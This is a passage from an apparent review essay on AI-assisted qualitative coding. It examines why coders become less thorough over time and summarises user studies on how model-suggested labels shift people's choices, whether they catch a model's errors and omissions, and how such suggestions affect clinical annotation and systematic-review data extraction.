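Practice makes people faster, which can look like carelessness. The students who inspected circuit boards alone cut their time per block from 25 minutes to 15 and still found most of the late defects. A coder who spends half as long on transcript 25 as on transcript 2 may simply know the codebook better.

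**Drift** is a gradual change in how a coder applies a code. She may at first use "transport" only for difficulty reaching the hospital, then include parking, and later stop using it for complaints she has come to see as ordinary. Someone who compares her late coding with the original definitions will count those complaints as missed, although she read each one and decided not to apply the code.

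**Saturation** may be the hardest cause to tell apart from slackening, because both leave fewer new codes in the late transcripts. *LLMCode* (Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen, 2025) has an unusually detailed record of this. In its first study, 19 students on a master's-level game design research course collected online discussions and coded part of them by hand for about two hours. The software logged every change and had no AI features yet. Each student ended up with between 6 and 68 different codes.

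For 15 of these students, Oksanen and colleagues calculated what share of the codes applied in each period was new. The share fell over time, which they reasonably interpreted as the codebook becoming saturated. Some decline is also unavoidable, because the first code anyone applies is always new. But the students had joined a study of AI-assisted coding, and in the second session they used a model to code the rest of their material. Some may have expected this while they were coding by hand, and read less thoroughly as a result. The study did not test what they expected of the model or whether it affected their reading.

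A small calculation shows why such a log can't settle the matter. Suppose the texts contain 20 equally common ideas, and a coder finds every relevant passage. After she has coded n passages, the chance that the next one needs a new code is

(19/20)ⁿ.

That is 60% after 10 passages, 21% after 30 and 5% after 60. A perfectly attentive coder would therefore produce a steep decline.

When a coder slackens, the share of new codes can rise or fall, depending on what she misses. Suppose that after passage 30 she finds only half of the next 30, missing old and new ideas alike. She has then coded 45 passages instead of 60, and the chance that her next code is new is 10% instead of 5%, so her log looks less saturated than the attentive coder's. If she instead skims for familiar words after passage 30, catching all the old ideas but only half the new ones, the share of new codes drops at once from 21%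 to 12%, and her codebook appears to saturate early.

Saturation may also cause misses directly. Cymek describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears. Once new ideas have become rare, a coder may be more likely to miss the next one, even if she's rested and expects no help from anyone.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

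A workable design could use 40 short interview transcripts of similar length. Experienced coders would first read them without a model and agree on a list of relevant passages. The researchers would then choose or edit the transcripts so that each has four such passages, three routine and one odd. Every coder would receive the transcripts in a different random order. Each quarter of the job would contain 40 relevant passages, ten of them odd, whatever the order.

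The researchers would assign coders at random to three groups. They would tell the first group that no model reads the texts, the second that a model has already read them, and the third that a model will read them afterwards. No coder would see the model's suggestions, so the groups would differ only in what they expected. The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by running a real model on the texts for the second and third groups.

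The instructions should tell coders that the model codes the texts separately and that nobody will use the model to grade them. A coder who hears that a model "will go over the texts after you" may take this as a check on her work and read more closely. In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks, and they tended to spend longer on each image than people working alone.

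The main result would be the change in thoroughness from the first quarter to the last, compared between groups. If E and L are early and late thoroughness, the extra decline that comes with expecting a model is

D = (L − E) with a model expected − (L − E) with no model expected.

Suppose that coders who expect no model fall from 80% to 72%, and coders who expect one fall from 80% to 63%. Then D is −17 − (−8) = −9 percentage points. If the second group started at 71% and ended at 63%, D would be zero. The model would have made those coders less thorough throughout, but it would not have caused their decline. The circuit-board experiment couldn't distinguish these two cases.

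| Cause | What should happen to thoroughness | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Falls within each sitting in all groups | Recovers after a short break |
| Fatigue | Falls over the day in all groups | Recovers after a night's rest |
| Practice | Stays level or rises in all groups | Reading time falls |
| Drift | Seems to fall in all groups, for particular codes | Coders label early passages differently when they recode them at the end |
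| Saturation | Falls in all groups, mostly for routine passages | Shrinks if the study needs a count of every mention |
| Expecting the model, from the start | Lower from the first quarter in the groups that expect a model, with no extra decline | D is near zero |
| Expecting the model, increasingly | The groups start level, then those that expect a model fall further | D is clearly negative |

Tiredness and the model may also act together. In the previous section's example, reading a passage carefully is worth 0.2 to a coder working alone and 0.12 to one who puts the model's recall at 0.4. If the effort of reading it counts as 0.1 in the morning, both should read carefully. If tiredness raises that to 0.15 by late afternoon, the coder working alone should still read carefully, but the coder with the model should skim. Neither tiredness nor the model would have made her skim without the other.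 In the experiment, this would correctly appear as an effect of the model, but giving her a rest would fix it just as well as taking the model away.

The effect of expectation would be easier to see if half of the coders in the third group learned about the model only after the twentieth transcript. If their thoroughness dropped right afterward while the other groups' held steady, fatigue or saturation would be unlikely to explain the drop.

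The experiment would need more people than the inspection studies had. If the change from early to late varies between coders with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference between two groups requires about 44 coders per group. Cymek's experiments had about 20 per group, and each participant needed only an hour.

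## How do a model's suggestions change the codes people choose?

Several user studies have examined what people do when a model's codes appear beside the text. They deal mostly with the label a coder gives a passage she is already looking at, not with whether she still reads closely by the twenty-eighth transcript. For example, a coder might label a passage about a woman whose bus runs only twice a day "bus service cut" if she were working alone. If "transport" is already on the screen, she may accept it and move on.

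The studies date from 2021 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they used, so the studies' figures for the quality of the suggestions are out of date. People's willingness to accept suggestions has probably changed less, though better suggestions might well increase it.

### Picking an old code instead of writing a new one

In *Impact of Human-AI Interaction on User Trust and Reliance*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people new to qualitative coding to code Yelp reviews. After 15 to 20 minutes of training, each person coded eight short reviews in each of three ways: sentence by sentence, with one code for the whole paragraph, and with a code for any stretch of text they selected.

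When a participant selected text, the program suggested up to ten codes, and she could pick one or type her own. The model was a small classifier, not a large language model. It retrained throughout the session on her earlier codes, so it could only suggest codes she had already used.

Participants picked a suggested code 32% of the time for freely selected text, 26% for sentences and 16% for paragraphs. The rate also varied with the length of the codes. When codes were limited to three words, it was 40% for freely selected text but only 11% for paragraphs. Gao and colleagues attribute the low rate for paragraphs mainly to the classifier having too little data to learn from when a participant writes only eight codes.

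Individuals varied widely around these averages. Six of the 30 people took more than half of their codes from the list. With free selection, one person took none and another took 73%. With paragraphs, 11 people ignored the suggestions entirely.

A rate like this can understate the model's influence, because a coder who reads a suggestion, changes two words and types the result counts as having written her own code. Participants who wrote long codes for whole paragraphs seldom picked suggestions, yet they rated them 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, the highest score in the study. One said the suggestions were close to what they had in mind, "so I don't have to ponder excessively". The rate can also overstate the influence, because a coder may pick a suggestion, such as "good service", that she was about to type anyway.

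To find out whether the codes themselves changed, Gao and colleagues recruited six more people to code without AI under three of the study's nine combinations of text and code length. They then set a typical coder's results with suggestions beside a typical coder's results without them. These are some of the codes from the sentence-by-sentence task with a three-word limit:

| Subject | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
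|---|---|---|
| Food | bad food; ok food; good food | cold, old fries; okay pizza; coconut soup creamy |
| Service | bad service; ok service; good service | water not served; order mixup; friendly staff |
| Surroundings | bad decoration; dirty | jaded decor; new orleans vibe |

A restaurant owner can see what to fix from the code "cold, old fries", but learns from "bad food" only that a customer was unhappy. But more codes are not always better. The coder without suggestions also had separate codes for good pad thai, good chicken and good hot wings, which somebody would later have to merge. Gao and colleagues accept that less variety can make coding more focused, but worry that the results become superficial.

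This comparison is weak evidence because it is qualitative and each list comes from one coder whom the researchers considered typical. The coder without suggestions used 47 different codes and the coder with suggestions used 14, but the reviews had only about 35 sentences. The first coder therefore seems to have given some sentences more than one code, which may just have been her style. When participants could select any text and write codes of up to six words, the gap was much smaller (22 codes against 16). For long codes on whole paragraphs, there was hardly any difference.

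Still, coders probably accept a suggested code that fits well enough because picking it takes less effort than writing a new one. For example, a coder who wrote "long wait" in her first transcript might see it at the top of the list when she reaches "nobody told me why", and pick it instead of finding words for being left without an explanation. This classifier could only suggest codes she had already used, so any narrowing came from her own early vocabulary.

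### Experts who see GPT-4's labels first

A large language model can suggest codes that a coder has never used, and can suggest the same ones to everyone on a team. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The LLM Effect* with four experts in international policy. The experts worked with transcripts of roughly hour-long interviews with people who shape AI policy in India, and the model was an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

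In the first stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics unaided. The other two received the model's list of 22 topics, along with transcripts in which it had already labelled each paragraph. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and rarely thought of new ones. However, each expert seems to have read a different transcript, so differences between the transcripts may explain part of the gap. The unaided experts also knew that their colleagues had a model's help, which may have made them try harder.

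The second stage was a better comparison. All four experts assigned topics from an agreed list of 20 to the paragraphs of new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with the model's labels already in place, which they were to check and correct. Each transcript had one aided and one unaided reader. Choi and colleagues measured each expert's agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They report it as a percentage, with 100% for perfect agreement.

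| Transcript | Agreement with the model, unaided expert | Agreement with the model, aided expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.6% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 59.6% | 68.9% |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% |

On every transcript, agreement was higher with suggestions than without them. This consistency is more convincing than the extremely small p-value the paper reports for the difference, because the test counts each paragraph as an independent observation even though only four people did the coding.

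Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts were anchored, meaning that the first answer they saw pulled their own answers toward it. The results fit that explanation, but anchoring isn't necessarily harmful. An expert with 20 topics to keep in mind may forget one that plainly applies, and a suggestion can remind her. The study also doesn't show how often two unaided experts would have agreed, because only one expert labelled each transcript unaided. If two would have agreed only 45% of the time, the model's labels were no further from an expert's than a colleague's would have been.

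The experts also worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. These averages exclude one expert who was interrupted repeatedly. The speeds listed for each transcript show that this expert was faster without suggestions, at about 250 words a minute compared with 208. Including this expert changes the averages to about 221 with suggestions and 135 without, which reduces the gain from 134% to 64%.

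A pace of 225 words a minute is close to many adults' ordinary reading speed, and one aided expert reached 330. That leaves little time to weigh 20 topics for each paragraph. The experts may have saved time by deciding faster or by reading less closely, and only less close reading would be a loss of thoroughness. The study has no measure that separates the two.

### Crowdworkers and the answer key

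The largest of these studies found a similar shift in labels but no gain in speed. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and registered their hypotheses in advance. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written the 20-label codebook.

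Some crowdworkers saw only the quote. Others also saw labels from GPT-4, either as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each quote in each version. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowdworkers also gave, depending on how many of the five had to give a label for it to count.

| Crowdworkers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
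|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement among the five crowdworkers was most common when the labels were already highlighted. Crowdworkers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the screen labeled them as AI-generated. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, also raised the overlap, but to a lower level, 65% when three of the five had to agree.

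People who saw no suggestions took 54 seconds per quote, those who saw GPT-4's took between 66 and 79, and those who saw Llama's took 91. People who saw suggestions spent part of the extra time answering a question about how good they were. Schroeder and colleagues also cite an earlier study of SenseMate, a coding tool, in which people with AI suggestions took longer. So people can accept most of a model's suggestions without hurrying, and a high acceptance rate is not evidence that they skipped the text.

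The crowdworkers also answered test questions about quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand. They failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between the versions. This is evidence that GPT-4's suggestions didn't make people stop paying attention altogether. But someone who read every quote and let GPT-4 settle the difficult labels would still pass such easy questions.

The shift was large enough to change what an analyst might report. Without suggestions, the crowdworkers applied "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotes, making it the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions in a list, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second with "Getting back to normal". The study doesn't show which count is right. Unaided crowdworkers may have overlooked the label in a long codebook, or GPT-4 may have applied it too loosely.

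Uptake also distorts the measurement of the model itself. Researchers often score a model against labels from people, which serve as the answer key. A common score is F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key that the model found:

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (labels from the model + labels in the key).

Suppose a model marks 20 passages as "cost". Coders working without its labels also mark 20, and 10 of these match the model's, so F1 is 20/40, or 0.50. Now suppose the coders see the model's labels first. They accept six of the 10 passages that only the model had marked, and leave out four of the 10 that only they would have marked. Their answer key now has 22 passages, 16 of them shared with the model, so F1 rises to 32/42, or 0.76, even though the model's labels have not changed.

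Schroeder and colleagues found a rise of about this size. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions made the most difference on labels where people and the model had disagreed to begin with. GPT-4's score for a label about trust and relationships with community organizations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score for discussion of the post-pandemic future stayed at 0.81.

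If a team asks assistants to correct a model's labels and then uses the corrected file to measure the model's accuracy, the result partly reflects how willing the assistants were to accept the model's labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where they treated each participant's final code as the right answer.

These crowdworkers had no ties to the community and no special knowledge of its concerns. The policy experts' agreement with GPT-4 also rose substantially, but four experts are too few to show whether expertise helps people resist the model's suggestions.

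### Higher agreement with few accepted suggestions

An older study shows that suggestions can accompany higher agreement even when people rarely accept them. In *Cody*, Rietz and Maedche (2021) gave 11 people with coding experience a codebook they could add to and a week to code a set of interviews about teaching in higher education. Five used MAXQDA, and six used Cody, a system the researchers had built before the current language models existed.

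Cody suggested codes in two ways. When a coder created a code, Cody proposed a keyword rule for it, such as "promot* AND not AND importan*", which she could edit. It then marked every sentence that matched. A simple statistical model also learned from the coder's own annotations and suggested codes for other sentences.

Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two coders, was 0.332 among the coders who used Cody and 0.085 among those who used MAXQDA. Both are low, since the usual advice is to discount conclusions from coding with an alpha below 0.67. The average working time was almost the same, at 5 hours 22 minutes with Cody and 5 hours 20 minutes with MAXQDA, though Rietz and Maedche caution against drawing conclusions about time from such a small study.

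Accepting the same suggestions probably doesn't explain why Cody's users agreed more. The six coders accepted 215 suggestions, but one person accepted 139 of them, and three accepted seven or fewer each over the whole week.

Rietz and Maedche say they can't determine what caused the gain in agreement. Writing rules may have made coders think harder about what each code meant, as several of them said in interviews. Or part of the gain may have come from where coders started and stopped their highlighting. Cody made suggestions sentence by sentence, and its users often coded whole sentences, while MAXQDA users marked anything from a single word to several paragraphs. If highlighting explains part of the gain, coders may not have agreed any more about what the text meant.

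Cody's users also had a reason to distrust its suggestions that users of a language model lack. They had written many of the rules themselves, and a bad rule could suddenly produce 120 suggestions. Some participants in an earlier test of the system felt responsible for its mistakes. When a language model suggests a fluent but wrong label, the coder can't attribute the error to a rule she wrote.

### Second thoughts after coding by hand

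In the studies by Choi and Schroeder, people saw the model's labels before choosing their own. Oksanen and colleagues reversed the order in the second study of their LLMCode system. Seven designers coded texts by hand for about 45 minutes and then saw what GPT-4o had marked in the same texts, in another colour beside their own codes. They spent a similar time trying to bring the model's coding closer to theirs, and they thought aloud as they worked.

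Comparing her codes with the model's helped one participant understand one of her own codes better, even if she changed none of them. For comments about a game, she had used "novelty" and "lore" where the model used "surprise" and "story". She wondered whether the model's codes added anything, and worked out that "lore" was more about the facts of the game's world and how things had happened in it.

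Another participant had coded a passage as "background info", but deleted her code when she saw that the model had left the passage unmarked. She took the missing label to mean that the passage didn't matter, though it may only have reflected the examples the model had received in that round. In the next round, the model labelled the same passage "Participant Background", and she coded it again, using the model's wording. She admitted that the model had influenced her.

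This case is relevant to omissions because the coder had already found the passage on her own. Coding by hand first protects a coder from missing what the model missed, but only if she keeps her own codes when the model's differ.

The task encouraged such changes. The researchers asked participants to improve two scores that measured how closely the model's coding matched their own, and invited them to revise their own annotations, so participants could raise the scores by copying the model. Coders often change their minds on a second reading anyway, and the study had no comparison group that revised its codes without AI. With seven participants, the study can show that both reactions happen, but not how common they are.

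Other participants hesitated to use the model's codes. One didn't know whether to include them at all, since she had already done the coding herself. Another objected that the model had coded very short answers such as "yes", and called relying on its annotations "a leap of faith".

### What coders say about suggestions

Most people who try suggestions say they like them. All four policy experts surveyed by Choi and colleagues still wanted recommendations from a language model after the study, although concerns about bias and over-reliance remained. The two experts who drew up topics with the model's help at first doubted its general labels but became more comfortable with them. Their spoken comments don't show whether this was well-founded trust or the start of complacency.

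The 18 researchers in the DeTAILS evaluation likewise reported a lower workload. The crowdworkers who saw suggestions generally felt more confident in their answers, and better able to explain the community's concerns, than those who saw none. These are all opinions or self-reports, and the crowdworkers may have felt they understood the community because they had absorbed GPT-4's account of it.

People can also rate suggestions as unhelpful and still use them. In the Yelp study, participants who selected text freely and wrote codes of any permitted length rated the suggestions only 1.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, the lowest rating of all. They still took 32% of their codes from the list.

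Coders seem aware of some of the risks. In Rietz and Maedche's interviews, participants worried about accepting suggestions too quickly, especially when tired. One MAXQDA user said she would check such a system a few times at the start, and once it had proved right, "I would not doubt that in the future". She was predicting her own behavior with a tool she hadn't used, but a coder could plausibly stop checking in this way. Researchers in other interview studies have expressed similar fears, but none of these interviews shows how often coders accept suggestions uncritically.

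One of Cody's users stopped looking for new suggestions in text he had already coded, saying that "towards the end, I didn't bother". He had noticed that more would appear anyway. This sounds like slackening, but he did not say that he had skipped any of the interviews.

### Labels that coders no longer add

A suggestion can draw a coder toward the model's label, but it can also stop her from adding one of her own. The second effect is closer to an omission error, and the policy experts' results contain some evidence of it. Choi and colleagues report that the experts gave 44.0% of the model's labels when unaided and 71.4% when aided. The model gave 57.7% of the experts' unaided labels and 79.5% of their aided ones. Combining these figures for each transcript gives a rough count of the labels that only the expert gave.

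| For every 100 labels from the model | Unaided expert | Aided expert |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that both gave | 44 | 71 |
| Labels that only the model gave | 56 | 29 |
| Labels that only the expert gave | 31 | 19 |

The aided experts rejected 29 of every 100 labels the model suggested and added 19 of their own. But unaided experts gave 31 labels that the model had not, and on all four transcripts experts added fewer such labels when they had suggestions. The aided experts may have overlooked some of the 12 missing labels because the paragraph wasn't blank, and left out others because they decided the model's label already covered the point. Nobody can tell which labels were overlooked without a list of those each paragraph should have had.

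The first stage also hints that people may overlook topics the model misses. The four experts' final list of 20 topics included five that the model had missed: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. All five came from the pair who had worked without suggestions. Most of these topics covered only a small part of the transcripts, but civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first set, so the model's omissions weren't limited to rare topics. During the final discussion the experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance, which covered just 6%. The pair who worked with suggestions hadn't thought of that topic, though the four experts together might have, even if they had all begun with the model's list.

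Suggestions can also reduce omissions. Two of Cody's users said they went back over the text to check suggestions, and one believed he would otherwise have missed passages. If he was right, the suggestions raised the recall of his finished coding, though they didn't improve his first reading. Rietz and Maedche didn't count how many passages coders recovered this way.

The evidence that suggestions change which codes people choose is fairly good, at least for language models whose labels are visible from the start. There is much less evidence about passages people leave unread. In the Yelp study, suggestions appeared only after a participant had selected text, so they could not help with passages the participant skipped. The crowdworkers saw only one short quote at a time. None of these studies measured how much of the text people read closely.

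## Do people notice what the model got wrong or left out?

When experts disagree about the right label, researchers can't count how many of a model's mistakes a coder let through. They have therefore studied simpler tasks with right answers that can be established beforehand, such as checking a number against a table, marking every company name in a news article, or tagging each word as a noun or a verb. In these tasks, they can count the wrong suggestions people accept and, in some cases, the omissions they fail to correct.

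As with the circuit boards, people know beforehand what they are looking for, which makes these tasks easier than inductive coding.

### Judging a label and searching for one

A coder who sees "forgetting" beside the sentence about the letter on the fridge has to decide whether that code fits. If the model has left a sentence unmarked, she has to read it without any prompt and think of the code herself, which with a 20-code codebook means considering 20 possibilities.

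Missing labels are also usually harder to find than wrong ones because they are scattered among more passages. Suppose the thirty transcripts contain 1,500 passages. The model labels 100 of them "transport", 10 wrongly, and misses 20 others that should have the label. The coder has to read 100 passages to find the 10 wrong labels, or 10 passages for each, but 1,400 to find the 20 missing ones, or 70 for each. She will probably catch a larger share of the wrong labels than of the missing ones, even if she doesn't trust the model too much.

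### Wrong numbers in emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, one at a time. Every table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the person marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as those from business travel, but not those from the electricity a company buys.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves rather than using an AI, so that they could control the errors. They knew the right values from earlier work by experts.

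They varied three things at random and then scored people on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

| What varied | Result on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a value had to type the right one | 68% accuracy if they had to, 66% if not, with fewer rejections |
| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
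| Whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

These accuracies are not high. Rejecting every suggestion without looking at the table would have been 57% accurate, and accepting every one would have been 43% accurate.

People who had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was two points higher before Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics, and no different afterward. The extra work clearly made people object less, but it didn't make the finished data worse, perhaps because some people looked for the right value before objecting and found that the suggestion was correct. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop*, as published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026, mentions the increase in wrong values accepted but not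 the decrease in right values rejected.

A coder can accept the model's label with one click or none but has to think to replace it, so she may drop some of her objections. Whether this harms her coding depends on how many of those objections were valid.

Participants whose first three AI suggestions were correct did not miss more errors afterwards than other participants, which is evidence against the idea that trust builds with each correct label. But three suggestions are few compared with the two hundred labels a coder might check. They can also change someone's opinion of the AI only if that person can tell whether they are right, and participants misjudged about a third of the later suggestions.

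The experiment provides little evidence on whether people became less thorough as they went on. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others, but they may have sped up because they had learned the task. The software didn't record the order in which each person saw the tables, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may have been too few for tiredness to matter.

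If people skim because careful checking doesn't seem worth the effort, a bonus for accuracy should make it more worthwhile. But this bonus was small. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, worth less than eight pence on average, on top of a fee of £1.95. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best.

**Attitudes to AI.** A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical rejected more suggestions, let fewer errors through and were more accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. In the older monitoring study by Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more of the machine's failures, so the link between attitude and performance seems to differ between tasks.

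The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the suggestions were wrong. Rejecting suggestions pays when more than half of them are bad, and few people would keep using a model like that. Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Accuracy when 4 of 7 are wrong | Accuracy when 1 of 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 75% | 35% | 71% | 66% |
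| Enthusiast | 65% | 28% | 68% | 71% |

With the better model, the sceptic still catches more errors, but she also changes so many correct labels to wrong ones that her file is less accurate overall. A team that chose sceptical coders because of this experiment might be disappointed.

People caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. A wrong code is more like these last two cases than like a typing error, because a coder has to understand the code to see that "I had the letter on the fridge" shouldn't be coded as forgetting.

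Nobody did the task without suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how far the AI's value misled people.

The task also couldn't show whether people notice omissions, because every screen gave participants a value to judge and identified the figure to check. To test this, Beck and colleagues would have needed to include reports with emissions figures that the supposed AI had missed, and leave participants to find them.

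### Names that the assistant left unmarked

Greinacher and Horn (2018), in *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*, did leave such gaps on purpose. They asked 66 people with no experience of the work to mark the names of people and organizations in 14 German news articles, which had about 6,000 words and 310 names in total. Each person worked through four blocks of text, two with suggestions and two without.

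The suggestions came from a simulated assistant that marked 10%, 50% or 90% of the names correctly, depending on the group. Participants had to correct its mistakes and add the names it missed. Greinacher and Horn copied the pattern of mistakes from a real name-finding program. About seven in ten of that program's errors were names it missed, and most of the rest were marks that covered too few or too many words.

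The assistant with 10% recall made no significant difference to speed or quality. With the 50% recall assistant, people got 87.6% of the names right, compared with 83.9% without suggestions, and missed 36% fewer names. They also took about 1.7 seconds less per correct name, down from 8.2 seconds, but this varied so much that some people were probably slower. The 90% recall assistant also improved performance. It was the only one that made the work feel lighter, and none of the three made it feel less monotonous.

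So a model that gets only half the names right can still help people miss fewer names. Greinacher and Horn don't separately report how people did on the names the assistant missed, but their totals allow a rough estimate.

With the 50% assistant, people ended with about 88 of every 100 names right. If they kept all 50 correct suggestions, they supplied or corrected about 38 of the other 50, or about 75%, compared with the 84% they got right without suggestions. However, the 75% combines names the assistant left unmarked with names it marked wrongly, and people may have spoiled a few correct suggestions. If they spoiled about 9% of them, the difference disappears.

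The fall in missed names is better evidence of whether people noticed omissions. If the simulated errors followed the real program's pattern, the assistant left a little over a third of the names in these blocks unmarked. People had little reason to miss a marked name, so if they had spotted unmarked names as often as when they worked alone, their misses should have fallen by nearly two thirds. Instead, they fell by 36%. By this estimate, people missed an unmarked name almost twice as often when the assistant had marked other names in the text.

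The estimate assumes that the unmarked names were no harder to spot than the others. That seems likely, since Greinacher and Horn randomized the suggestions instead of using a real program's output. The estimate agrees with an earlier claim by Fort and colleagues about marking names. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) summarizes their claim that annotators favour what is already marked, which keeps them from noticing names that are not. Neither result shows whether annotators miss names because they make less effort or because the existing marks misdirect their attention.

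### Grammatical tags

Fort and Sagot studied part-of-speech tagging, in which an annotator labels every word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Because every word must have a tag, this kind of omission cannot happen, and a program's errors are all wrong labels.

Two annotators tagged 50 English sentences by hand. Later they corrected tags that two programs had given the same sentences. Half the sentences had tags from a good program, which was 96.4% accurate on a larger set of text, and half had tags from a poor one, which was 81.6% accurate.

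| Program | Annotator | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy when correcting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | More accurate | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Good | Less accurate | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Poor | More accurate | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Poor | Less accurate | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator did better with either program than without one. The more accurate annotator did about as well with the good program but worse with the poor one, making errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Each half had only about 500 words, so this drop amounts to about 12 extra errors by one person. Both annotators had already tagged these sentences once, which should have made the second round easier, so the drop is more striking and the other annotator's gains are less so.

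The more accurate annotator also tended to repeat the good program's mistakes, such as calling a past participle an adjective, whereas the mistakes this annotator made by hand were scattered. Repeated mistakes can produce a false finding when someone counts labels across a whole study, because they don't partly cancel out as scattered ones do.

Both annotators felt that they concentrated more when they worked by hand, but also that working by hand left more room for oversights. These impressions can both be true, because tagging every word from scratch gives even an alert annotator many chances to make a mistake.

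The results also roughly show how many wrong tags the annotators removed. The poor program would have made about 96 errors in its half, and the annotators ended with 22 and 25, so they removed about three quarters. The good program would have made about 18, and they ended with 9 and 15, so they removed about half in one case and a fifth in the other. These figures assume that each program did as well on these sentences as on the larger set, and that the annotators added no errors of their own.

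The few errors a good program makes may be the hard ones. People may also check less when the tags look good. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people who tagged an Alsatian dialect adjusted their correcting effort to how good the suggestions seemed.

Other early work on suggested labels was mostly favourable. Fort and Sagot describe a large tagging project in which working by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags and led to about 50% more errors. They also describe an experiment by Rehbein and colleagues in which six annotators labelled the meaning of sentences. Poor suggestions did not corrupt the annotators' judgment overall.

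### Clinical text

Omissions are possible again in medical text, because only some of the words need a mark. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues tested suggestions on 1,400 clinical trial announcements in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (2013). Annotators with suggestions spent 14% to 22% less time per marked term, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of annotators without suggestions.

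*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes a similar outcome for two annotators of pathology reports, who worked faster with little change in quality, but it warns that a different program might have done harm. In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, one expert and one novice did better with suggestions than without (F1 of 0.896 versus 0.820). They used a different program when working without suggestions, so other features of the software may have contributed.

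These studies found little or no harm, which is somewhat reassuring for a coder with a fixed codebook of well-defined terms. But the average can stay the same while people miss different items, as seems to have happened with the news articles. Beck and colleagues add that studies often judge quality by how much annotators agree, and that seeing the same suggestions can inflate this agreement.

The answer key can hide omissions too. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, South, Mowery and colleagues studied de-identification, which means removing names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. An omission here can expose someone's medical history. Seven annotators each received some batches of documents already marked by a program and some unmarked, assigned at random, which is a strong design. But they built the answer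 key by reconciling the annotators' own marks, so it would lack any name that every reader of a document had overlooked.

The batches with marks also came with a second aid, which searched for repeats of whatever the annotator had just marked, so any difference between the two kinds of batch could be due to either aid. The second aid helps with omissions, but only after a person has found the first example.

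### Facts from medical studies

Systematic reviews offer a more recent case, involving large language models and professional readers. A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Reviewers first extract the data by reading each study and copying out facts such as the number of patients, their average age, the dose and the results.

People who check a model's extractions seem to have more omissions than errors to correct. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) compared three models and found that what they extracted was mostly right, but that all of them omitted key information. Customized instructions raised their recall by up to 15%.

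Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this arrangement in six ongoing systematic reviews. Versions of the model Claude extracted data that a person then verified, while other people extracted data from the same studies without AI. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the people who judged the results did not know which method had produced them.

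| | AI with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of recorded facts that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with any error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. On these figures, the verifiers were at least as thorough as people who worked without AI. This is probably the best evidence that checking a model's work doesn't have to make people miss more.

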